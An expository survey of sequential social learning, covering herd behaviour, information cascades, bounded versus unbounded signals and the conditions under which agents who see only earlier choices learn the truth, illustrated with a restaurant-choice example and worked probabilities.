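# Can agents who see only their predecessors' decisions learn the truth?

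## What is the problem, and what counts as learning?

Sequential social learning is the study of what people can learn from the choices of those who came before them. Decision-makers, called agents, face the same question one after another. Each has some imperfect evidence of her own and can see earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them. Economists use the model to study how new technologies, medical treatments and political opinions spread, and engineers use much the same model for networks of sensors that can pass on only short messages. The main question in both fields is whether the agents end up choosing correctly.

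The question arose twice, first in 1969, when the information theorist Thomas Cover published "Hypothesis Testing with Finite Statistics", on how to decide between two hypotheses from an endless run of data when the memory can hold only a few different values. According to the survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), Cover found a rule that changes over time and succeeds with four memory values. Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis connect this kind of problem to learning from predecessors in *On Learning with Finite Memory* (2012), where they point out that a person who remembers only her last decision is in the same position as a line of people who each see only the decision just before their own.

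Economists took up the subject in 1992, in two independent papers. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, tried to explain why sensible people so often do what everyone else is doing. Cover could pick whatever decision rule worked best, whereas the economists assumed that each agent tries only to be right herself, and worked out the consequences for those who decide after her.

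### The model

Suppose one of two restaurants, A and B, is better, but nobody knows which. The state of the world is which restaurant is better, and each is equally likely at the outset to be the better one. Diners arrive one at a time in a fixed order that everyone knows. Each chooses once and cannot delay the choice.

Before choosing, each diner gets a private signal, say a tip from a friend, which nobody else sees. Suppose the tip points to the better restaurant 70 per cent of the time, whichever restaurant that is. The signals are independent once the state is fixed. If A is better, for example, one diner's bad tip does not make a bad tip more likely for the next. This would fail if all the diners had read the same review. Doctors choosing between two treatments fit the same description, with each doctor's clinical experience as the signal.

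A diner gains 1 if she picks the better restaurant and 0 if she does not, so she picks the one more likely to be better. Her payoff depends only on this, and not on queues, company or whether she helps later diners choose well. Bikhchandani and colleagues list the usual explanations for uniform behaviour, including penalties for deviants, gains from doing what others do, and a taste for conformity. The basic model leaves all of these out, so diners in it imitate others only because earlier choices carry information about which restaurant is better.

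Each diner sees either every earlier choice in order (full history) or only the choice made immediately before hers (one-predecessor observation). In both cases, she never sees anyone else's signal, and no one who has eaten tells her how the food was. Everyone knows how reliable the signals are and that the others also reason correctly.

### Putting one's own signal together with other people's choices

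A diner's private belief, q, is the probability she would give to A from her own signal alone. With a 70 per cent signal, q is 0.7 after a tip for A and 0.3 after a tip for B. The social belief is the probability of A given only the choices she has observed.

Bayes' rule combines the two most simply in the form of odds, meaning the probability of A divided by the probability of B:

posterior odds = social odds × likelihood ratio of the signal

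The likelihood ratio of a signal is the chance of getting that signal if A is better, divided by the chance if B is better. It is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, for a tip in favour of A and 3/7 for a tip in favour of B.

Suppose earlier choices have brought the social belief in A to 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5. A tip for A raises the odds to 1.5 × 7/3 = 3.5, a probability of about 78 per cent. A tip for B lowers them to 1.5 × 3/7 ≈ 0.64, about 39 per cent, and the diner goes to B. If the social belief is instead 80 per cent, or odds of 4, a tip for B lowers the odds only to about 1.7. A is still the better choice at 63 per cent, so the diner goes there against her own evidence.

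Since the two restaurants start out equally likely to be the better one, the likelihood ratio of a signal is q/(1 − q), and the posterior odds exceed 1 exactly when q is greater than 1 minus the social belief. At a social belief of 80 per cent, a diner chooses B only if their private belief is below 20 per cent. Theorists often take logarithms so that the log-odds from the two sources add.

Choices count as evidence in the same way. An observer who sees a diner pick A multiplies the social odds by the ratio of that choice's probability if A is better to its probability if B is better. The first diner has nobody to watch and follows her tip, so her choice carries the same ratio as her tip, 7/3. A later diner's choice depends partly on what she saw, so it may reveal less about her tip. If she would have picked A whatever her tip, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing from her choice.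 Diners who reason carefully can therefore settle on the wrong restaurant.

### Signals with a limit and signals without one

Whether agents learn the truth depends heavily on how strong a single signal can be. Signals are bounded if private beliefs always stay between β and 1 − β for some β above 0. The 70 per cent tip is bounded, with β = 0.3. Signals are unbounded if they can be arbitrarily strong evidence for either state, though no single signal is conclusive.

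The standard unbounded example is a Gaussian signal. Each diner gets a reading from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +0.5 if A is better and at −0.5 if B is better. A diner who chose A whenever her reading was positive, and B otherwise, would be right 69 per cent of the time, so on average this signal is about as good as the tip. But readings differ in strength. A reading of s has a likelihood ratio of e^s, so a reading of 1 gives a private belief of 73 per cent, a reading of 3 gives 95 per cent, and a reading of 5 gives over 99 per cent. Strong readings are rare. When A is better, about 0.6 per cent of diners get one above 3, and about three in a million get one above 5.

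Suppose B is better but the social belief in A has reached 80 per cent. No diner with a 70 per cent tip will go to B. But with Gaussian signals, about 19 per cent of diners get a reading low enough to choose B anyway, and later diners can learn from their choices.

A signal is unbounded if the private beliefs it produces can come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, whatever the range of the signal's own values. In their survey of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) give two signals that both take values between 0 and 1. In the first, the probability density of a value s is 1/2 + s in one state and 3/2 − s in the other. Private beliefs then stay between 1/4 and 3/4, so the signal is bounded. In the second, the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s. The private belief then equals s, which can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so the signal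 is unbounded.

Theorists describe a signal by F, the distribution of private beliefs averaged over the two states, where F(x) is the chance that a diner's private belief is at most x. In the second example, F(x) = x, so all private beliefs are equally common. The more probability F has near 0 and 1, the more often diners get very strong signals.

No data could show whether real signals are bounded, since extremely rare strong signals look like none at all. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude in the same survey that the choice between bounded and unbounded signals is largely a matter of convenience in applied work. That is fair for applications, but the theorems about an endless line of agents depend heavily on which is assumed.

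### What would happen if every signal were public

The benchmark is a line of diners who can see each other's tips as well as their choices. By the law of large numbers, the share of tips that point to the better restaurant settles at 70 per cent, so anyone far enough down the line can tell which restaurant is better. Mossel and Tamuz (2014) note in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* that when tips are equally reliable, no rule does better than following the majority. The majority among 11 tips is right 92 per cent of the time, and among 21 tips about 97 per cent.

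Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026, *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*) observe that with public signals the chance of a mistake falls exponentially along the line, even when the signals are weak and bounded, so the total number of mistakes is small. If each tip is right 70 per cent of the time, the expected number of diners who choose wrongly in the whole infinite line is about 2.6, by a standard random-walk calculation.

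Banerjee's restaurant example shows that people who see only earlier choices can all make the wrong one. One hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, with a prior probability of 51 per cent that A is better. Ninety-nine have signals favouring B, but the one person with a signal favouring A chooses first, and everyone ends up at A. If each signal were right 70 per cent of the time, the pooled evidence would favour B by odds of about 10^36 to 1.

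Some information is inevitably lost, because a choice between two restaurants cannot convey how strong the diner's signal was. Her choice also reflects what she saw beforehand, and later diners cannot always separate this from her signal. It is still reasonable to study agents who see only choices, because sensors may lack the capacity to send their full readings, and people's actions may be more credible than their reports of what they know.

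### Three senses of learning

Let e_n be the chance that the n-th diner chooses wrongly. The weakest sense of success is learning in probability, which means that e_n shrinks to 0 as n grows. Almost-sure learning, which economists often call asymptotic learning, requires that with probability 1 only finitely many diners choose wrongly, so everyone after some point is right. Efficient learning, a criterion from *On the Efficiency of Social Learning* (Rosenberg and Vieille, 2019), requires the expected total number of wrong choices, which is the sum of all the e_n, to be finite.

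Learning in probability does not guarantee efficient learning. Let e_n = 1/(n + 1), so that the first diner errs half the time and the ninety-ninth one time in a hundred. The chance of a mistake goes to 0, so there is learning in probability. But the expected number of mistakes, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit, so learning is not efficient. The growth is slow, with about 13.4 mistakes expected over the first million diners.

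Whether learning is almost sure depends on how the mistakes are related to one another. Suppose first that they are independent and that their probabilities add up to infinity. Then, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, infinitely many mistakes happen with probability 1. Mistakes become rarer but never stop, so learning is not almost sure.

Now suppose that the mistakes all come at the start. Before anyone arrives, chance fixes a number N, which is at least n with probability 1/(n + 1). The first N diners choose wrongly and everyone after them chooses correctly. Each diner errs exactly as often as before, but every line of diners makes only finitely many mistakes, so learning is almost sure. It is still inefficient. Half of all lines make no mistakes, but one in a thousand makes at least 999, and long runs of mistakes are common enough to make the average number of mistakes infinite.

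If the chance of a mistake fell faster, as 1/(n + 1)², the expected total number of mistakes would be about 0.64, so learning would be efficient. It would also be almost sure, however the mistakes were correlated, because a random quantity with a finite average is finite with probability 1. Efficient learning implies almost-sure learning, which implies learning in probability, but neither converse holds.

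All three senses are needed because the answer changes with what agents can see. When rational agents see the full history, learning in probability and almost-sure learning are equivalent, as the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues explains, so scattered mistakes cannot go on forever. Drakopoulos and colleagues found that the two can differ when agents see only a few recent choices and follow designed rules. Almost-sure and efficient learning can differ even with full history. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) showed that the expected time until the last mistake can be finite or infinite, depending on the distribution of private signals.

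## How can careful reasoners all end up choosing wrongly?

The simplest model in which careful people can all end up choosing wrongly is the binary model that Bikhchandani and colleagues published in 1992. The restaurant example fits it exactly, with two restaurants, tips that are right 70 per cent of the time, and diners who each see all the earlier diners' choices.

### The first few diners

Suppose the first diner, who simply follows her tip, goes to A. Everyone after her then knows that her tip favoured A.

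The second diner therefore has two tips to go on, her own and the one she infers from the first diner's choice. If both favour A, she goes to A. If hers favours B, the two cancel out, and each restaurant is equally likely to be the better one. She is then indifferent, so the model needs a rule for ties. In the 1992 paper, an indifferent agent tosses a fair coin. In the revised version of their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues have her follow her own tip. The choice of rule changes the model's numbers a good deal.

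Under the own-tip rule, if the first two diners both went to A, both had tips for A, and the social odds are 7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.4. A third diner with a tip for B multiplies these odds by 3/7 and gets 7/3, so A is still the better choice with probability 70 per cent. She goes to A whatever her tip, so she is in an information cascade.

With the coin rule, the second visit to A is weaker evidence, because the second diner may have had a tip for B and chosen A by coin toss. She goes to A 85 per cent of the time if A is better and 65 per cent of the time if B is. The social odds in favour of A after two visits are therefore 7/3 × 85/65 ≈ 3.05. A tip for B lowers them to about 1.3, which is a 57 per cent chance that A is better, so the third diner again goes to A whatever her tip.

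The fourth diner can work all this out, so she learns nothing from the third diner's choice. She has the same evidence as the third diner had and does the same, and so does everyone after her. The cascade never ends, whether or not A is the better restaurant.

Under either rule, if the first two diners choose differently, their tips must have differed. The tips cancel out, so the third diner is in the same position as the first.

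A diner is in a cascade if her tip no longer affects her choice, whereas a herd forms when everyone from some point on chooses alike. Here a cascade always leads to a herd, because all later diners have tips of the same strength and the same evidence from others. If the tenth diner were a food critic with a far more reliable tip, she might go elsewhere, and the cascade would end. A herd can also form for good reasons, as it does when all tips are public.

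### Why a cascade always starts

Let d be the number of visits to A minus the number of visits to B. When d is 0, the next diner follows her tip. When d is 1 or −1, she is in the same position as the second diner. Once d reaches 2 or −2, a cascade has begun. A diner who knew only d would therefore choose just as well as one who had watched the whole line.

Until a cascade starts, each successive pair of diners begins at d = 0. If both choose the same restaurant, a cascade starts; if they split, d returns to 0. With the own-tip rule, they split only if their tips differ. If a tip is right with probability p, this has probability 2p(1 − p), or 0.42 when p is 0.7. The chance that k pairs in a row all split is 0.42^k, which shrinks to 0 as k grows, so a cascade eventually starts with probability 1. After ten diners, the chance that none has started is about 1.3 per cent. With the coin rule, a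 split also requires the second diner's coin toss to match her tip. That halves the chance of a split to 0.21, and the chance of no cascade after ten diners is then about 0.04 per cent.

Weak tips delay a cascade only slightly. Under the own-tip rule, fewer than four diners on average act on their own tips before a cascade begins, even if tips are barely better than chance.

In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a cascade starts with probability 1 whenever signals take a finite number of values, none of them conclusive. Suppose that agents far down the line were still using their own signals. The choices before them would then reflect a great many independent signals, and by the law of large numbers these would make the right choice almost certain. No single signal of limited strength could then change anyone's mind, so those agents would not be using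 their signals after all. (Signals of unlimited strength escape this argument.)

### How often the cascade is right

Suppose A is better and diners follow their own tips when indifferent. A pair both go to A with probability p² and both go to B with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise they split, and the next pair faces the same situation. Splits only postpone the outcome, so the chance that the cascade is correct is

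p² / [p² + (1 − p)²],

which is 0.49/0.58 ≈ 0.845 when p is 0.7. Hino, Irie and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment*, get the same result by treating d as a random walk that stops when it reaches 2 or −2.

With the coin rule, the first diner goes to A with probability p. The second then does so with probability p + (1 − p)/2, which equals (1 + p)/2. Both go to A with probability p(1 + p)/2 and both go to B with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. The two add up to 1 − p + p², so the chance of a correct cascade is

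p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)],

or 0.595/0.79 ≈ 0.753 when p is 0.7.

| Chance that a tip is right | Lone diner | Late diner, coin rule | Late diner, own-tip rule | Late diner, public tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.566 | 0.599 | tends to 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.753 | 0.845 | tends to 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.940 | 0.988 | tends to 1 |

When tips are right 70 per cent of the time, a lone diner's accuracy could improve by at most 30 percentage points. Watching others adds about 5 points under the coin rule and about 14 under the own-tip rule. In the 2021 version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that observing choices delivers less than half of the possible gain. This is true of the coin rule, which they use there, however good the tips are. Under the own-tip rule, the share exceeds half once tips are right more than about 71 per cent of the time. When tips are very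 weak, late diners do hardly better than a lone diner under either rule.

### Why sensible choices add up to a bad result

Every diner in this story reasons well. Under the own-tip rule, a third diner who has seen two visits to A and has a tip for B has a 70 per cent chance of being right if she goes to A and a 30 per cent chance if she goes to B. Going to B would reveal her tip to every later diner, but she gains nothing from that, so she goes to A. Economists call such an unpriced effect on other people an externality, and Banerjee named this one the "herd externality". Once diners ignore their tips, their choices reveal nothing new, so the thousandth diner knows no more than the third.

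An indifferent diner is right half the time whatever she does, so she can help later diners without hurting her own chances by following her tip instead of tossing a coin. With 70 per cent tips, if all indifferent diners did this, late diners would be right 84.5 per cent of the time instead of 75.3. Mild overconfidence can have a similar effect. In an example from the 2021 survey, the second diner slightly overrates her own tip, so she follows it instead of tossing a coin, and everyone else knows this. That one change raises the accuracy of late diners to about 80.6 per cent.

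Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing each other's choices. Suppose the first 11 diners choose alone and everyone after them sees what they chose. The majority of the 11 is right 92 per cent of the time, so every later diner can be right at least that often. The 11 diners make about 1.1 more mistakes in total than they would in an ordinary line under the own-tip rule, but the next 15 diners avoid enough mistakes to make up for this.

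It can be a mistake to let the best-informed person go first. If the first diner's tip is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent, the second diner copies the first even when their tips disagree. Everyone after them does the same, so the whole line is right only 71 per cent of the time. The 2021 survey notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority. The 1992 paper suggests that a patient who wants a second opinion might do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said.

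### The same tips in a different order

Suppose the first four tips are A, A, B, B, in that order. The first two diners go to A and start a cascade, so the third and fourth go there too, against their tips, and so does everyone after them. If the same tips come in the order B, B, A, A, everyone goes to B. If the tips had been public, the evidence would have been evenly split after four diners in both cases, and the order would not have mattered. Economists call an outcome path dependent if it depends on the order of events in this way.

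The first diner's luck has a lasting effect on later diners' accuracy. With the own-tip rule, late diners are right about 95 per cent of the time if she chose correctly and 59 per cent of the time if she did not. Hino and colleagues show that this gap converges to p(1 − p) / [p² + (1 − p)²], here about 36 percentage points, as the line grows. If tips were public, the gap would shrink to 0.

The 1992 paper suggests tonsil operations as a possible example. In England in 1938, doctors in some regions removed tonsils at half the national rate and in others at three times that rate, and investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. Cascades that began differently in different places would produce this pattern, but so would regional differences in training, so the case illustrates the model without testing it.

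### Why long cascades break easily

When people conform because they fear punishment or like company, each new follower makes the behaviour harder to change, but this isn't true in a cascade, because new followers add no evidence. Even after a million visits to A, the evidence for A is still worth two tips at most.

Suppose a newspaper then publishes a review in favour of B, which every later diner reads. If the review is as reliable as a tip, it lowers the odds under the own-tip rule from 5.4 to 7/3. The next diner is now in the second diner's position and will choose B if she has a tip for it, so the cascade is over. With the coin rule, the evidence behind the cascade is weaker, and a review that is right only a little over 57 per cent of the time is enough to end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues claimed in 1992 that a public signal weaker than one person's private signal can break a cascade,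 but this depends on their coin rule. Under the own-tip rule, the review has to be at least as reliable as a tip.

When a cascade breaks, diners go back to using their tips. They may settle on A again, but each break gives the line another chance to choose correctly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when signals are right 75 per cent of the time and a few extra signals of the same quality become public at random. Without public signals, the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand agents raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

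The possibility that the world has changed can also break a cascade. In another of their examples, signals are right 90 per cent of the time, and just before the 101st agent there is a 10 per cent chance that the state is drawn again at random. Since the new state may be the same as the old one, the right choice changes with probability 5 per cent. Agents cannot tell whether it has changed, so they start using their signals again. The common behaviour then reverses with a probability of at least 9.35 per cent, nearly twice the probability that the right choice has changed. Bikhchandani and colleagues think fads may arise this way.

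### When better information makes things worse

Public information can do harm if it comes too early. Suppose the newspaper publishes its review before the first diner arrives, and the review is right 71 per cent of the time. Every diner follows it, even against her own tip. The first two diners are right one percentage point more often than they would have been without the review, but everyone from the third on does worse. Late diners would otherwise have been right 75.3 or 84.5 per cent of the time, depending on the tie rule, so a review good enough to start a cascade at once helps them only if it is more accurate than that. If the same review comes out once a cascade is under way, it can only help, because diners' choices have already stopped revealing anything about their tips.

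Even a very weak public signal can leave an agent worse off. In an example from the 1992 paper, an agent's private signal can be bad, middling or good, and the first agent adopts a new product unless her signal is bad. If she refuses, the second agent therefore knows her signal was bad. Suppose both agents also see a public signal that is right 51 per cent of the time. When it is unfavourable, the first agent refuses on a middling signal too, so the second can no longer tell whether the first agent's signal was bad or middling. Adding the public signal lowers the second agent's expected gain by more than a quarter, from 0.0425 to 0.0311, even though she sees it too.

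Better private signals can also make a correct cascade less likely. Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025), in *Observational Learning with a Budget*, consider a planner who can pay to make signals more reliable in either state. Suppose diners follow their own tips when indifferent, and tips start out 70 per cent reliable whichever restaurant is better. If the planner makes them slightly more reliable when B is better, the chance of a correct cascade drops from 0.84 to 0.75. Misleading tips for A become rarer, so a tip for A is now slightly stronger evidence than a tip for B. A second diner who sees a visit to A and has a tip for B is therefore no longer indifferent and copies the first, so a single visit to A is enough to start a cascade. A planner with a small budget may do better not to spend all of it.

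### Banerjee's model: a herd with endless options

A herd also forms in Banerjee's formal model of 1992, where agents choose not between two restaurants but among infinitely many options, the points on a line from 0 to 1. One point pays a prize and the others pay nothing. Each agent receives a signal with probability α. The signal is the winning point with probability β and otherwise a point chosen at random. Others cannot see whether an agent had a signal.

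The first agent follows her signal if she has one and picks 0 if she does not. If the second agent has no signal, she copies the first. If her signal differs from the first agent's, the two are equally likely to be right, and Banerjee assumes that she follows her own, which keeps copying to a minimum.

Suppose the first two agents have chosen the same point, not 0, and the third has a signal for another point. The first agent's signal is as good as the third's. The second agent may have copied the first, but she may also have had a signal for the same point, in which case the point must be right, because two mistaken signals have no chance of landing on the same point. The odds in favour of the predecessors' point over the third agent's own are therefore 1 + αβ/(1 − α), which is always more than 1, so the third agent chooses their point. Later agents do the same unless their signal is for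 a point that someone has already chosen, in which case they know that point is the right one.

The line therefore fails if nobody has picked the winning point by the time an agent without a signal copies a predecessor. The first signal is wrong with probability 1 − β. After that, the failure depends on an agent without a signal arriving before one with a correct signal, which has probability (1 − α)/[1 − α(1 − β)]. Multiplying the two gives the chance that nobody ever finds the prize:

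(1 − α)(1 − β) / [1 − α(1 − β)].

If α and β are both one half, this is one third, no matter how long the line is. If the same agents chose without seeing each other's choices, about a quarter of them would find the prize.

Having endless options does not help agents in Banerjee's model because a near miss earns nothing. If agents were guessing a number and lost only a little for being slightly off, each would shift her guess towards her own signal, and later agents could infer the signal from the guess. In Banerjee's model, an agent gains nothing by choosing a point between her predecessor's choice and her own signal, so she either copies exactly or follows her signal, and when she copies, nobody learns her signal.

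Banerjee also considers a larger prize, such as a patent might provide, for the first person to find the winning point. This makes agents slower to join a crowd, but if the extra reward is small, the herd forms as before.

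## When everyone sees all earlier choices, when do they learn the truth?

In the binary model, a wrong cascade lasts forever because no single private signal is strong enough to outweigh the choices that started it. If signals varied in strength, an agent with an unusually strong one might still reverse the cascade.

Smith and Sørensen (2000) show in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that a herd forms with probability 1 when there are two states, a finite number of choices, and agents who see all earlier choices and share the same preferences. If signals are unbounded, meaning that arbitrarily strong signals can occur, however rarely, the herd almost surely settles on the right choice, so agents learn the truth. If signals are bounded, the herd settles on a wrong choice with positive probability.

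The starting belief makes no difference either. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, notes that with two states, if wrong herds can happen from one starting belief, they can happen from every starting belief that leaves both states possible. (With three or more states this can fail.)

### Why the social belief settles

The proof is easiest to follow with the unbounded signal from the first section that makes all private beliefs between 0 and 1 equally common. When the social belief in A is 80 per cent, diners with a private belief in A below 20 per cent go to B. They make up 4 per cent of diners if A is better and 36 per cent if B is better.

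By Bayes' rule, a visit to A raises the social belief from 80 to about 86 per cent, and a visit to B lowers it to about 31 per cent. The probability of a visit to A is 89.6 per cent. The average of the two new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 80 per cent.

On average, an observer's belief after the next visit equals the current belief, whatever the signals. An observer who expected to be more confident in A after the next visit would already have reason to be more confident now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale that stays between fixed limits, as a probability must, settles to some value with probability 1. That value can differ from one line of diners to another.

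This leaves open whether the social belief could settle on certainty in the wrong restaurant. To rule that out, suppose A is better and follow the odds in favour of B. Let a be the chance that the next diner goes to A if A is better, and b the chance that she goes to A if B is better. A visit to A multiplies the odds in favour of B by b/a, and a visit to B multiplies them by (1 − b)/(1 − a). Since A is in fact better, the average multiplier is

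a × b/a + (1 − a) × (1 − b)/(1 − a) = b + 1 − b = 1.

So the odds in favour of the wrong restaurant are also a martingale. They start at 1 and average 1 at every point in the line, so they can't grow without limit with positive probability. By a standard inequality for martingales, the chance that these odds ever reach k to 1 is at most 1/k. The chance that the social belief in the wrong restaurant ever reaches 99 per cent is therefore at most 1 in 99, however long the line.

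### Where the social belief can settle

The social belief cannot settle at a value where choices still carry information. With the signals above, it cannot settle at 80 per cent, because the next visit would move it to 86 or 31 per cent. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the law of large numbers leads to the same conclusion. If the social belief stayed close to 80 per cent, about 96 per cent of diners would go to A if A were better but only 64 per cent if B were, so after enough visits the share choosing A would show which was better.

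Observers' shared belief can settle only where they would learn nothing from the next choice. Chen calls such a belief stationary. When all diners want the same thing, a belief is stationary only if everyone would make the same choice whatever her signal. If some diners went to A and others to B, those who went to B would have stronger evidence for B, and there are more such diners when B is better, so observers would learn from the choice. The same argument holds with more than two choices, but it can fail when diners have opposite tastes, because one group's choices can then mask the other's.

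With unbounded signals, for any social belief short of certainty, some diners have signals strong enough to overcome it. The only stationary beliefs are therefore 0 and 1. The social belief cannot settle on certainty in the wrong restaurant, so it must settle on certainty in the right one.

With bounded signals, there are many stationary beliefs. Private beliefs in A never fall below β, so once the social belief reaches 1 − β, nobody's signal is strong enough to send them to B. Every social belief of at least 1 − β is therefore stationary, and so is every social belief of at most β.

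Bounded signals also stop the social belief from moving far past these boundaries. Diners use their signals only while the social odds are at most (1 − β)/β. One more choice cannot be stronger evidence than the strongest signal, so it multiplies the odds by at most (1 − β)/β again. If the two restaurants start out equally likely to be better, the odds can therefore never exceed ((1 − β)/β)². With β = 0.3, the limit is about 5.4, or a social belief of 84.5 per cent. Because the social belief always settles short of certainty, some herds are wrong.

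### Why one contrary choice can undo a long run

The argument so far covers only beliefs, and it needs one more step to show that choices settle too. Suppose a diner goes to B after a thousand visits to A. She knew about those visits, had her own signal, and judged B more likely to be better. The next diner does not know that signal, but she knows that a careful person with more information than the history alone preferred B. Before considering her own signal, she should therefore prefer B too. So a single visit to B lowers the social belief in A to 50 per cent or less, however high it was before.

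Smith and Sørensen call this the overturning principle. If diners kept switching between A and B forever, the social belief would keep crossing 50 per cent, so it could settle only there. But at 50 per cent diners still use their signals, so the next choice would move the belief away again. Since the social belief does settle, diners must eventually stop switching, and a herd begins.

When all private beliefs are equally common, each visit adds exactly 2 to the odds in favour of the restaurant the diner chose. If the first thousand diners all choose A, the odds in favour of A reach 2,001 to 1. The odds in favour of B are then close to 0, so one visit to B raises them to just over 2 to 1. The change is this large because only a diner with a private belief in A below 1 in 2,002 would have gone to B. About one diner in a thousand has such a belief if B is better, but only one in four million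 if A is.

Few people would react this strongly to one person leaving a crowd of a thousand. The principle assumes that everyone is certain that everyone else is rational. In *Observational Learning* (2018), their entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, Smith and Sørensen cite laboratory evidence that casts doubt on that assumption. They therefore also study lines in which a fraction of agents ignore all evidence. Suppose 10 per cent of diners always go to A and 10 per cent always go to B. At social odds of 2,001 to 1, a visit to B then lowers the odds only to about 1,985 to 1, because the visitor is almost certainly one of those who always go there.

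With such diners in the line, the social belief still settles at the same kinds of values, so unbounded signals still reveal the truth. But the overturning principle fails, so the simple proof that choices settle no longer works. Smith and Sørensen still showed that the rational agents eventually herd if signals are bounded and the strongest ones are not too rare. In that case the social belief settles so quickly that only finitely many rational agents go against the crowd.

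### Herds without cascades

In the binary model, a herd starts because diners begin to ignore their signals. With unbounded signals, a herd still forms even though no diner ever ignores hers. Smith and Sørensen call this a limit cascade, because the social belief approaches the point at which diners would ignore their signals but never reaches it.

Everyone from some point on goes to A, although each of them might have gone to B, because contrary choices become rare very quickly. If A is better and all private beliefs are equally common, the first diner goes to B with probability 1/4. If she goes to A, the second diner goes to B with probability 1/16, and if both go to A, the third goes to B with probability 1/36. According to a note in the New Palgrave entry, when such probabilities have a finite sum, there is a positive chance that nobody ever breaks the run. Here they add up to about 0.41,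 and the chance that every diner in the infinite line goes to A is 2/π, or about 64 per cent.

If B is better, a line can also start with a run of visits to A, but with probability 1 someone eventually goes to B. The chance that the first ten diners all go to A is about 3 per cent. For the first hundred it is about 0.3 per cent, and it keeps falling towards 0 as the line gets longer.

Bounded signals can also produce a limit cascade. Suppose private beliefs always lie between 1/3 and 2/3, with every value in that range equally likely. Diners would ignore their signals at social odds of 2 to 1 (a social belief of 2/3). Each visit to A brings the odds closer to 2 to 1, but they never reach it. The table follows a line in which every diner so far has gone to A.

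| Visits to A so far | Odds for A, private beliefs from 0 to 1 | Chance that the next diner goes to B if A is better | Odds for A, private beliefs from 1/3 to 2/3 | Chance that the next diner goes to B if A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 6.3% | 1.40 | 19% |
| 2 | 5 | 2.8% | 1.65 | 9.2% |
| 3 | 7 | 1.6% | 1.80 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 11 | 0.7% | 1.94 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 21 | 0.2% | 1.997 | 0.07% |

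Whether signals are bounded or unbounded, contrary choices soon become very rare. With unbounded signals, the odds in favour of A grow without limit as a run of visits to A lengthens, so a long run is strong evidence. With bounded signals, even an endless run gives odds of only 2 to 1 in favour of A. If B is better, every diner still chooses A in about 19 per cent of lines.

Someone who saw only the choices would find it hard to tell a limit cascade from a cascade. A limit cascade is even easier to disturb, because the social belief is right at the boundary. Suppose the odds on A are very close to 2, and a newspaper whose reviews are right only 55 per cent of the time recommends B. The odds fall to about 1.64, and the next diner has about an 18 per cent chance of choosing B if B is better and a 10 per cent chance if A is. In the binary model, a review this weak would not break a cascade under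 either tie rule.

### When true cascades arise

Whether a cascade or a limit cascade forms depends on whether one choice can move the social belief past the boundary. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Information Cascades* (Herrera and Hörner, 2012) gives the exact condition for a cascade when a higher signal is always better news for A.

Let g_A(s) be the probability density of signal s if A is better, and G_A(s) the chance that the signal is at most s. Define g_B and G_B in the same way for the case where B is better. A diner goes to A if her signal is above some cut-off s. At the cut-off she is indifferent, so the social odds in favour of A must equal g_B(s)/g_A(s). A visit to A shows only that her signal was above s, so it multiplies the odds by [1 − G_A(s)]/[1 − G_B(s)]. The new odds are therefore 1/H(s), where

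H(s) = [g_A(s)/(1 − G_A(s))] / [g_B(s)/(1 − G_B(s))].

Statisticians call H the hazard ratio. In studies of lifespans, its numerator and denominator are each the death rate at age s among people who have survived to that age.

When the social odds are higher, diners need less evidence of their own to choose A, so the cut-off is lower. If H increases with s, higher odds before a visit to A therefore lead to higher odds after it. At the boundary, everyone goes to A and the odds do not change, so odds that start below the boundary stay below it and no cascade on A can start. A matching condition for visits to B rules out cascades on B. Herrera and Hörner prove that both conditions are also necessary. If either fails, a cascade occurs with positive probability for some starting belief and some payoffs.

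The condition fails in the binary model. When the social belief is just under 70 per cent, a visit to A reveals a tip for A and raises the odds to almost 5.4. When the social belief is just over 70 per cent, diners go to A whatever their tips, so a visit reveals nothing and the odds stay at about 7/3. A slight increase in the odds before the visit can therefore cause a large drop in the odds after it. Herrera and Hörner show that such drops always occur when signals have a finite number of values, which is why the 1992 models always produced cascades.

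Continuous signals can produce cascades too. In an example from the New Palgrave entry, private beliefs again lie between 1/3 and 2/3, but beliefs near the two ends are much more common than those in the middle. The first visit to A raises the social belief to 62.5 per cent and the second raises it to 68 per cent, past the boundary of 66.7 per cent. The third diner then ignores her signal, as in the binary model. The two models behave alike here because a signal that is nearly always close to one of two values is almost binary.

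Herrera and Hörner also give an example in which signals are unbounded in one direction only. Evidence for A can be arbitrarily strong, but evidence for B never lowers the private belief in A below 40 per cent. If the odds start even, a single visit to A raises the odds on A to about 1.84. Once the odds are above 1.5, even the strongest evidence for B cannot outweigh them, so everyone after that goes to A.

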